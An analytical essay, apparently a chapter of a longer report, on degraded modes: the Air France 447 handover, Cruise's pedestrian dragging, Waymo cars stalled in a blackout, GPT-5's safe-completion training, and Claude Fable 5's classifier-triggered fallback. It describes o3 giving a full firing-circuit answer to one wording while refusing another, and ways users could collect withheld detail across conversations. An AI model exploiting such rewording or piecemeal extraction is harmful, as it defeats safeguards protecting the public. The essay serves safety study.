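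In the same cases, however, the design had already failed before flight 447, even though nobody had crashed. It relied on crews to recognise the fault and apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but the investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had followed the procedure, and four did not identify the problem correctly. Nine received stall warnings, which crews in such incidents often thought were false. The BEA also describes a 2003 flight by the airline TAM, which it left out of the thirteen because there was no crew report. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then responded to repeated stall warnings by pushing down hard, and recovered.

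The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to handle abnormal conditions. The operator then has to step in when the work is hardest, with skills that have faded through lack of use. Someone who has only been monitoring a process also lacks a detailed sense of its current state. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She suggested regular spells of manual control, or simulator practice where that was impractical, but warned that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

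Flight 447 fits this argument closely. In the previous 30 days, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours but only two take-offs and one landing. Many of those hours would have given him little practice in flying by hand, and almost none at high altitude.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability mainly as a liability, because training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt. The thirteen crews support this point, since they flew safely without following the procedure. But the same freedom to improvise allowed the pilot of flight 447 to keep pulling back on the stick.

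The French courts have also disagreed about responsibility. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, and a trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026, called them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court held that they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including Pitot icing and inadequate pilot training. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court.

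The design explanation is better supported for about the first half minute, because other crews were also surprised, distrusted the warning and did not use the procedure. The long pull on the stick is harder to attribute to the design alone, though the flight director may have encouraged it. This case matters for choosing a degraded mode because the remaining harm (r) depended heavily on who received control, and an average over successful recoveries would have hidden that.

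### Experiments on taking over

Researchers have studied handovers most extensively in cars, often in driving simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected mean takeover times from 129 studies of vehicles with at least level 2 automation. At level 2, the car handles both steering and speed while the driver supervises. They compared pairs of conditions within studies, looked for correlations between studies, and fitted a statistical model combining both kinds of evidence.

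With all three methods, drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when alerted by sound or vibration rather than by a visual alert or not at all. They were also faster when they were not holding a device or looking at another task, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found that takeover alerts reduced takeover time by 64.7 percent and head-up displays by 14.8 percent.

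Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean to take control, and that collisions occur among these outliers. The 2019 analysis also measured how quickly people took over, not how well they did it. The pilot of flight 447 took the controls almost at once, but his first movements began the climb. Experiments cited by Hawkins and colleagues suggest that drivers, too, need far longer to steady their steering than to grab the wheel. A mode that hands over control should therefore keep the system reasonably safe while the person works out what has happened.

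### What the person taking over must know

When a system switches to a mode with less autonomy, a person has to take over some of its work. That person must know that the mode has changed, what no longer works, and what to do next. On flight 447, the alarm made it obvious that the autopilot was off, but the change in the flight director was easy to miss.

When automation hands back control, it should tell operators what state it left the system in, as well as which functions were lost. The automatic thrust control had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, and the engines stayed at 84 percent of their reference fan speed, although level flight required 95 percent. The flying pilot had to correct this while also dealing with the roll.

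Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which required crews to switch off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust, then set the pitch and thrust from memory or from a table. Air France had split it into an emergency manoeuvre, for when the flight was in danger, and a follow-up checklist. The BEA found that the checklist did not repeat the instruction to switch off the automatic systems, so a crew who judged the manoeuvre unnecessary would not be reminded to do it. No message identified the airspeed fault, so the pilots had to diagnose it before they could choose the procedure. When an operator restricts an AI agent and asks people to approve its actions, the first request should include the reason for the restriction and a usable next step.

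## Driverless cars that stop: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

A driverless taxi carries nobody who can take over, as the pilots of flight 447 had to, so it needs a safe state it can reach on its own, which is almost always a standstill. Twice in San Francisco, driverless cars caused harm or blocked the road while following procedures meant to make them safe. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. In December 2025, a power cut left cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, standing in the road while they waited for confirmation from remote staff.

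### The minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering association's glossary of driving automation. J3016 calls the response that brings the vehicle to this stop the fallback. In AI products, that word usually means switching to a weaker model. At level 3 of SAE's scale, a person must be ready to perform the fallback. Driverless taxis are level 4, so the car must be able to perform it alone within a set area and set conditions. The car may have to drive more slowly before it stops, which J3016 compares to limp-home mode.

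Under J3016, the car may stop in its path, leave the traffic lanes or drive back to its depot. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a car on a highway that has a minor sensor fault and might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might stop at once. ISO (2024) sorts these manoeuvres into types, from a straight stop to a stop on the road shoulder, and sets out principles for choosing among them. It does not cover the detection methods that trigger them.

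Documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describe five degraded states for its cars. In the mildest, the car finished its shift and then went for service. In the second, it completed its current trip under tighter limits and returned to base. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually under a backup system while steering away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. More severe faults made the car stop sooner, with fewer options for where to stop. Pulling over clears the road, but the car has to detect what is beside and in front of it. Stopping in its lane requires little more than working brakes, though it leaves an obstacle in traffic.

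A car can also request remote assistance, which J3016 defines as a person elsewhere giving the car information or advice while the car continues to do the driving. For example, a car might stop for an object in its lane, and an assistant looking through its cameras might see that the object is an empty bag and tell it to proceed. The car stays stopped until someone responds.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS (2022), objects that the SAE definition makes success nearly automatic if a minimal risk condition is whatever stop the car can manage. He proposes separating the attainable condition, the best this particular car can do, from the expected condition, what a fully working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors,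 the attainable condition may be a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even though it chose the best option it had left.

The term "minimal risk condition" also overstates the safety of that condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be minimal, and that J3016, by its own terms, is not a safety standard.

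### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. The light turned green and both set off. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

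Cruise's filing includes an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
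| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds puts it in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Between the two stops the car reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of the car's behavior before the collision, because it had been accelerating while she was in its lane and did not react when the Nissan struck her. They largely agree about the second movement. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been some impact and would have investigated before driving on.

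The car moved because the system got the location of the impact wrong. When its sensors registered a collision, the software looked up where nearby objects had been just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's own body hid her from the relevant lidar sensors, except for a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded an impact on the side of the car. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

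The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place and the car drove on to find one. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. As Koopman notes, the parts worked as built but were inadequate for the situation, a kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses and conventional fault detection tends to miss.

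A separate check on the wheels triggered the degraded state at 5.8 seconds. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The monitoring software treated this difference as a sign that the car could no longer move accurately, and stopped it without detecting that anyone was underneath. Koopman reports that the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the idle fuel cut in Toyota's engines, this crude check limited the harm after more sophisticated software had gone wrong.

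### When moving to safety is the hazard

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape on a car's side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane could be involved in another collision. Driving slowly for a few metres removes that risk, but it can maim or kill a person who is under the car. Cruise's software misclassified the situation and applied this otherwise reasonable rule, which let the car move again regardless of how reliable the classification was.

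Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote assistance centre before moving. Remote review is useful as a safeguard only if the car waits for it, but this car restarted about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It was already pulling over when the centre's staff connected, within about five seconds of the impact, so they had no chance to approve or refuse the move.

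Suppose staying stopped in the lane for a minute while somebody checks the cameras does one unit of harm on average, and driving off with a person underneath does 10,000 units. The car should then move on its own only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. A system that had been tracking a pedestrian seconds earlier, lost track of her and then detected an impact had no basis for an estimate that low.

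AI agents can make a similar mistake when they clean up after an interruption. An agent that undoes its changes when an operator halts it mid-task could delete someone else's work if it has wrongly recorded that work as its own. Leaving everything in place is messier, but it gives a person time to check the changes.

### What happened to Cruise's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service on 24 October 2023. According to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set length. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver behind the wheel.

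The California DMV wrote in its order that the pull-over itself had "increased the risk of" further injury. It also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Cruise's representatives meant to reveal it by showing a 45-second video, but connection problems probably prevented the DMV from seeing the video properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The lawyers found no proof of intent to mislead, but they called the approach fundamentally flawed.

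Cruise's written answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, shows how engineering terms can obscure an event. On 19 October the company wrote that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition (MRC)" by leaving its lane. It enclosed the full video, but the written account left out the dragging. In December the commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions, and in January 2024 the company offered to settle for $75,000 and to report more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions.

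Cruise paused driverless operations in every city and recalled the driving systems of 950 cars. It said its software update would have kept the car stationary in the October collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

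### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a failure on PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Some Waymo cars stopped, though none crashed into anything or dragged anyone. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

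Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that a car may also send a request to remote staff to confirm that it has made the safest choice. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. On the day of the power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests for confirmation arrived in a burst. Staff fell behind, and Waymo acknowledged that the delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It did not say how many cars stalled or how long they waited.

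City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads so that emergency services could get through. Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

Under Smith's distinction, the stalled cars fell short of the expected condition. The road was passable, and human drivers were taking turns at the same junctions. The cars waiting for a reply had little wrong with them apart from needing one before they would proceed.

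### A whole fleet at once

Requests for remote confirmation queue like calls to a call centre. Suppose ten people can together answer 20 requests a minute. If cars send five requests a minute, at unrelated moments, each gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises this to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes for its turn. The cars run the same software, with the same degree of caution, as the day before, but a check that used to take seconds now blocks a junction for minutes.

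A small remote team is enough on ordinary days because cars need help at different times. A power cut can make many of them need help at once, just as ice affected all three airspeed probes on flight 447 together. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal this problem, and experience with smaller outages may not either. Waymo said its confirmation checks had been effective during smaller outages.

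The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because traffic can pass one stopped car but several can close a street. In a later piece for Stanford CIS, Smith observed that some of the cars were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving certain cars first or several at once. That may be difficult when the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

In the expected-loss comparison, the lost benefit (d) and the remaining harm (r) both depend on how many systems are in the degraded mode. Much of the loss also falls on people outside the service, such as a bus passenger or an ambulance crew stuck behind a waiting car, so an operator that counts only its own customers' delays will underestimate it.

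Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the company was rolling out the update. The update should reduce requests to staff when they are busiest. It also makes the cars depend on another shared source of information, and a wrong outage report could make a whole fleet cross junctions too decisively at the same time. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans with the city and update its training for emergency crews, but its account does not mention what a car should do when nobody answers its request.

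The return to the depots in waves is the part of the response that other operators could copy most directly. It schedules the exit from a degraded mode across the fleet, since hundreds of cars setting off together could have caused another jam. A company that makes its coding agents wait for human approval after a classifier flags a command faces a similar queue. If an update to a popular software package sets off the classifier everywhere, thousands of agents may stop and ask for approval within the same hour.

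### What the rules now require

The vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The rules come in two forms, a global technical regulation (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185. A UN Regulation takes effect for every party to the underlying treaty that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation relies on the safety case rather than a single performance threshold.

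The UN texts use the term "mitigated" risk condition, which is more accurate than "minimal". They leave manufacturers a lot of room to decide where the car should stop. According to a proposal for official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach the condition but do not prescribe the process or the end state. The proposal describes the expected result as a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights.

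This flexibility is reasonable because the right place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. The reporting duties are weaker. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting proposal from April 2026, noted that manufacturers had to report a failure to reach the condition when necessary, but the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached it in an unsafe place or when a conflict occurred on the way. Cruise's crash would presumably have been reportable anyway as a collision, but a car stopped at a dark junction with its hazard lights on might count as having successfully reached the condition.

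Some vehicles under the UN rules still have a user who can drive. In October 2026, four countries and a European safety group asked for a clarification that the system may begin to hand over control only if it can assess that this person is available to drive. GlobalAutoRegs lists the request.

In the United States, NHTSA dealt with the Cruise crash through an investigation, the recall and its crash-reporting rules. Those rules required companies to file reports 1, 10 and 30 days after a crash, describing what happened before, during and after it. Cruise's first two reports left out the pull-over and the dragging, and the third included them.

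California's new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, address obstruction more directly. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Once a company receives the order, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Remote staff must meet training and qualification standards. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, which would give the state a count that Waymo's account lacks. Some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the utilities commission's separate requirements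 for driverless taxis remain unchanged.

A two-minute deadline is hard to meet in a blackout. Cars in the zone may be stuck behind other vehicles or waiting for remote staff, and an order to leave could make them all need help at once. To comply, a company will need either spare staff or cars that can leave without remote help.

The DMV also gained the power to impose milder sanctions by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in certain weather, which amounts to a degraded mode for the whole company. A cap on fleet size would help with a jam like the one in December 2025, because the number of cars contributed to it. It would help less with a fault like Cruise's, because every car still on the road could misread a collision in the same way until the company changed the software.

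## Partial answers in place of refusals: GPT-5

A chatbot's refusal inconveniences only the person who asked, unlike a stalled driverless car, which blocks the traffic behind it. Refusal is therefore a safe state with few drawbacks for the operator, and AI companies long trained their chatbots to either answer fully or refuse. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a degraded mode between the two, in which the same model still responds but leaves out the details that would make the information dangerous.

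OpenAI trained the released GPT-5 models with this method, which it calls safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains how the method works and compares it with the company's earlier approach.

### Guessing the user's intent

Under the earlier approach, a model learned to answer in full if the user's intent seemed harmless and to refuse if it seemed malicious. Often the model could judge intent only from the wording of the request.

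Yuan and colleagues show the problem with two questions about fireworks. The first, phrased like an engineering exercise, asks which battery, wire length and current will reliably light a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025 trained to refuse, answered with figures and a parts list. The second question asks for the same information but begins by asking how to light the charge at a distance, and o3 refused in one sentence. Someone with bad intentions could therefore get the full answer by using the first wording, and a display technician who happened to use the second would be refused.

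In terms of the expected-loss comparison, o3 estimated the chance of harm (p) from a request's wording, then either answered or refused. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, because the wording is weak evidence of p and an attacker can rephrase the question.

### Three answers to one question

OpenAI's short public explanation, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that a person asking how to ignite a firework display might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. o3's full answer would help with all three, including the explosives, and its one-sentence refusal would not help even with the harmless purposes.

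GPT-5 began its answer to the engineering version by apologizing for leaving out the figures and the misfire calculation, and explained why. It then listed the American fire-safety standards for pyrotechnics, recommended the manufacturer's data sheet and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. It also offered a circuit model in symbols that the user could fill in with the manufacturer's numbers.

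A licensed technician loses little from this answer, because the data sheet is a better source than a chatbot, but a student with a physics exercise loses more. Somebody building a bomb gets no worked design, though the answer points to documents that contain some of the missing figures, so the remaining harm (r) is low but not zero.

This answer is close to a refusal with useful suggestions attached, and GPT-5 had concluded in its reasoning before answering that it must "refuse politely". OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing contains a clearer example of a partial answer. If a user asks for the most effective strategies of car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. That is enough for a car owner deciding whether to buy a steering lock, but probably not for an engineer designing one.

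### How the training works

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the safety policy for that kind of content. The model reasons about the policy and chooses one of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. A judge model then removes unsafe examples. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

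The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a numerical reward for each. One automated grader scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the training system multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe or definite breach of the policy scores 0 for safety, and a borderline breach gets an intermediate score. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers good alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

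Suppose full instructions for the fireworks circuit score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Their reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1. A partial answer that is equally safe but scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. If the question is harmless, a full answer gets 1, and withholding information would not increase the reward.

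Borderline answers are harder to score properly. A full answer with a safety score of 0.7 would earn 0.7 and beat the partial answer. The formula leaves out the size of the possible harm (H), so the safety grader has to account for it in the score. If a slight breach about shoplifting and a slight breach about a pathogen both scored 0.7, training would treat them alike.

OpenAI also changed the policy that the grader applies. Under the old rule on wrongdoing, the grader checked whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. It now checks whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or private data. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still refuse even general information that it would give to others.

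For everybody else, the limit depends on the content of the answer and is the same for every user, like the 15-degree throttle limit in a Toyota, so an attacker gains less by rewording a request. But the mode has no reliable exit condition for the licensed technician, since anyone can claim to hold a licence. It also lacks an independent monitor, because the model that writes the answer also controls what is left out.

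### What OpenAI's experiments found

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many ways, so safe-completion training may not explain all of the difference between their results.

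The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every request four times. An automated grader sorted the requests by intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 (a bare refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 4 (a full answer).

| Type of request | Controlled comparison: effect of safe-completion training | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
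|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safe answers up 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, helpfulness up by more than 1 point | Safe answers up 10 percentage points, much more helpful |

The large gain in helpfulness scores on malicious requests overstates how much the responses helped users. In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether he can pay for gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in his bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This response would probably score 2, compared with 1 for a bare refusal, although it gives the user nothing he wanted. Some legitimate users do benefit, because the grader tended to label arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

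For dual-use requests, the helpfulness scores cannot show the lost benefit (d) when a partial answer replaces a full one. The researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe answers. If the refusal-trained model gave a technician complete instructions and the grader marked them unsafe, the average excluded them.

A separate test with human reviewers included those answers. Three to five reviewers compared two anonymous answers to each of 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent; the rest were ties. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3 respectively, the safety figures were 90 and 85 percent,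 and the helpfulness figures were 56 and 32 percent.

The controlled results suggest that the method makes answers noticeably more helpful at about the same level of safety, with a safety gain mainly on dual-use requests. The reviewers were rating answers to other people's questions, so they may have rated partial answers more generously than a technician who needed the missing number.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so it gave at least 65 percent fewer moderately or highly harmful ones. In the controlled comparison on the same requests, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

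In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. A model that engages with more requests has more opportunities to reveal too much. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

### How users react

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how 480 participants in the United States felt when a chatbot held something back from them, which OpenAI's tests do not measure. Each participant asked chatbots eight questions, each with an assigned motive. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes might be to compile a coffee-table book or to find material to offend people. The chatbot returned a prepared answer of one of five types, and the participant rated it on 7-point scales. The table shows how much each type changed the average rating compared with a full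 answer.

| Type of answer | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Full answers averaged 5.38 for helpfulness and 2.30 for frustration. Partial compliance was clearly the best received of the restricted answers, and it lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

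These results support GPT-5's approach less than they appear to. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and does not say that anything is missing. GPT-5's fireworks answer openly declined part of the request and suggested other sources, so it more closely resembles a refusal with an alternative, which participants liked much less than partial compliance. OpenAI's reviewers preferred safe completions to answers from refusal-trained models, but they did not compare open omissions with hidden ones.

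The assigned motive had almost no effect on satisfaction. How well the answer matched a participant's expectations accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in satisfaction. However, participants rated both at the same time, and anyone who liked an answer would probably have rated it highly on both.

Zheng and colleagues also report that participants with a harmful motive reacted worse to restricted answers, especially to partial compliance. This is hard to establish from their design because half the participants received restricted answers only to harmful requests and the other half only to legitimate ones. The analysis therefore cannot separate the effect of motive from the effect of restricting the wrong person. Adding up the published coefficients for each role shows that partial compliance lowered helpfulness by 1.56 points for legitimate motives and 1.28 points for harmful ones,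 compared with a full answer in the same role.

That is about a third of the usefulness in each case, measured from the bottom of the scale. A mode that removes the same share of usefulness from both groups does no better than random refusal. However, the ratings only roughly measure real usefulness, and the questions were mild. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, which has no dangerous detail to leave out. The study therefore provides little evidence about r, though it is informative about users' reactions.

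The researchers then examined whether AI models choose the strategy people preferred. They collected answers from nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to their own 45 questions and 440 from another test set. The models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal, and it was the rarest kind when the request had a harmful motive. Six reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal types, and several ranked a bare refusal first when the motive was harmful.

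All these models predate GPT-5, whose training directly rewards useful partial answers. Zheng and colleagues treat the low rankings as a flaw in the reward models, but a grader has good reason to mark down an answer that is deliberately vague and conceals that fact.

### Partial answers that look complete

One question in the study was which methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions. Suppose the owner of a small company asks this, and the chatbot recommends firewalls and strong passwords but silently omits a defence because describing it would reveal how an attack works. The owner may then believe that his network is secure, whereas he would have called a specialist if the chatbot had refused to answer.

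His loss could then exceed the whole benefit of a full answer, making d greater than 1. In that case, the condition d + r < 1 fails even if the answer is useless to attackers. A partial answer is a safe substitute for a refusal only if the user can tell that it is partial.

Participants noticed that something was missing from partial compliance. On how far the chatbot had complied, they rated it 1.34 points below a full answer, while a bare refusal scored 4.18 points below. But they rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason, even though only the refusal disclosed that the chatbot was withholding information. Transparency ratings therefore can't replace a test of what users know. A better experiment would ask people to identify what an answer leaves out, or give them a task in which the omission matters.

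Hiding the omission does little to stop a determined attacker, because someone who needs the current for a firing circuit can see that the number is missing. It is most likely to mislead people who know too little about the subject to notice, many of whom are legitimate users. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later paper, proposes a more open approach that keeps the refusal but steers the rest of the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

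OpenAI's rules also favour openness. The *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, requires "refusal or safe completion" for some categories of request. If the model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. GPT-5's fireworks answer fits that rule, but partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it does not.

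A year later, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear on partial answers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and does, and harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Concealing an omission is hard to reconcile with either value, since some users will foreseeably rely on an answer they believe is complete. However, the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

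In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

How much a model can safely disclose about an omission depends partly on what the user already knows. GPT-5 could name the figures it left out of the fireworks answer because the user had already listed them. If a user asks a general question about a dangerous process, naming the missing steps would reveal which ones matter. The model can still say that it has left out operational detail and that the answer is not enough to carry out the process. Even then, a patient user could collect the parts over many conversations from answers that are each harmless, and a grader that scores one response at a time cannot detect this.

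## Claude Fable 5: flagged requests answered by a weaker model

OpenAI relies on GPT-5 to limit its own answers. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that a separate classifier flags. Prompts cannot draw out an ability that Opus 4.8 lacks, so the limit resembles the restricted throttle of a car's limp-home mode.

Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but a weaker model answers flagged requests in the fields where Anthropic considers Fable 5 most dangerous.

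### From request to fallback

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, describes what happens in the company's own apps:

1. Classifiers check every request for offensive cybersecurity, risky biology and chemistry, some work on building frontier AI models, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. They check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory.
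2. If a classifier fires, the app runs the same request on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. A notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable 5 again.

Because the classifiers read more than the user's message, a person can trigger a fallback without typing anything risky. A history student might trigger one by uploading a long book about the Cold War that has one chapter on biological weapons. Switching back to Fable 5 may not help, since the chapter is still in the conversation and the classifiers may flag it again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

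The exit condition is very weak, because the user can leave the degraded mode without approval or new evidence. A weak exit condition is less dangerous here than it was on flight 447, because Fable 5's classifiers check the conversation again at the next request.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

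When a developer's request to Fable 5 is flagged in Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use the model, the API by default returns a refusal that usually names the category of risk. Developers have to opt into fallback to have another model answer. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a setting that picks the recommended model for each category, or a list of up to three models to try in order. A request for the model's internal reasoning has no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands.

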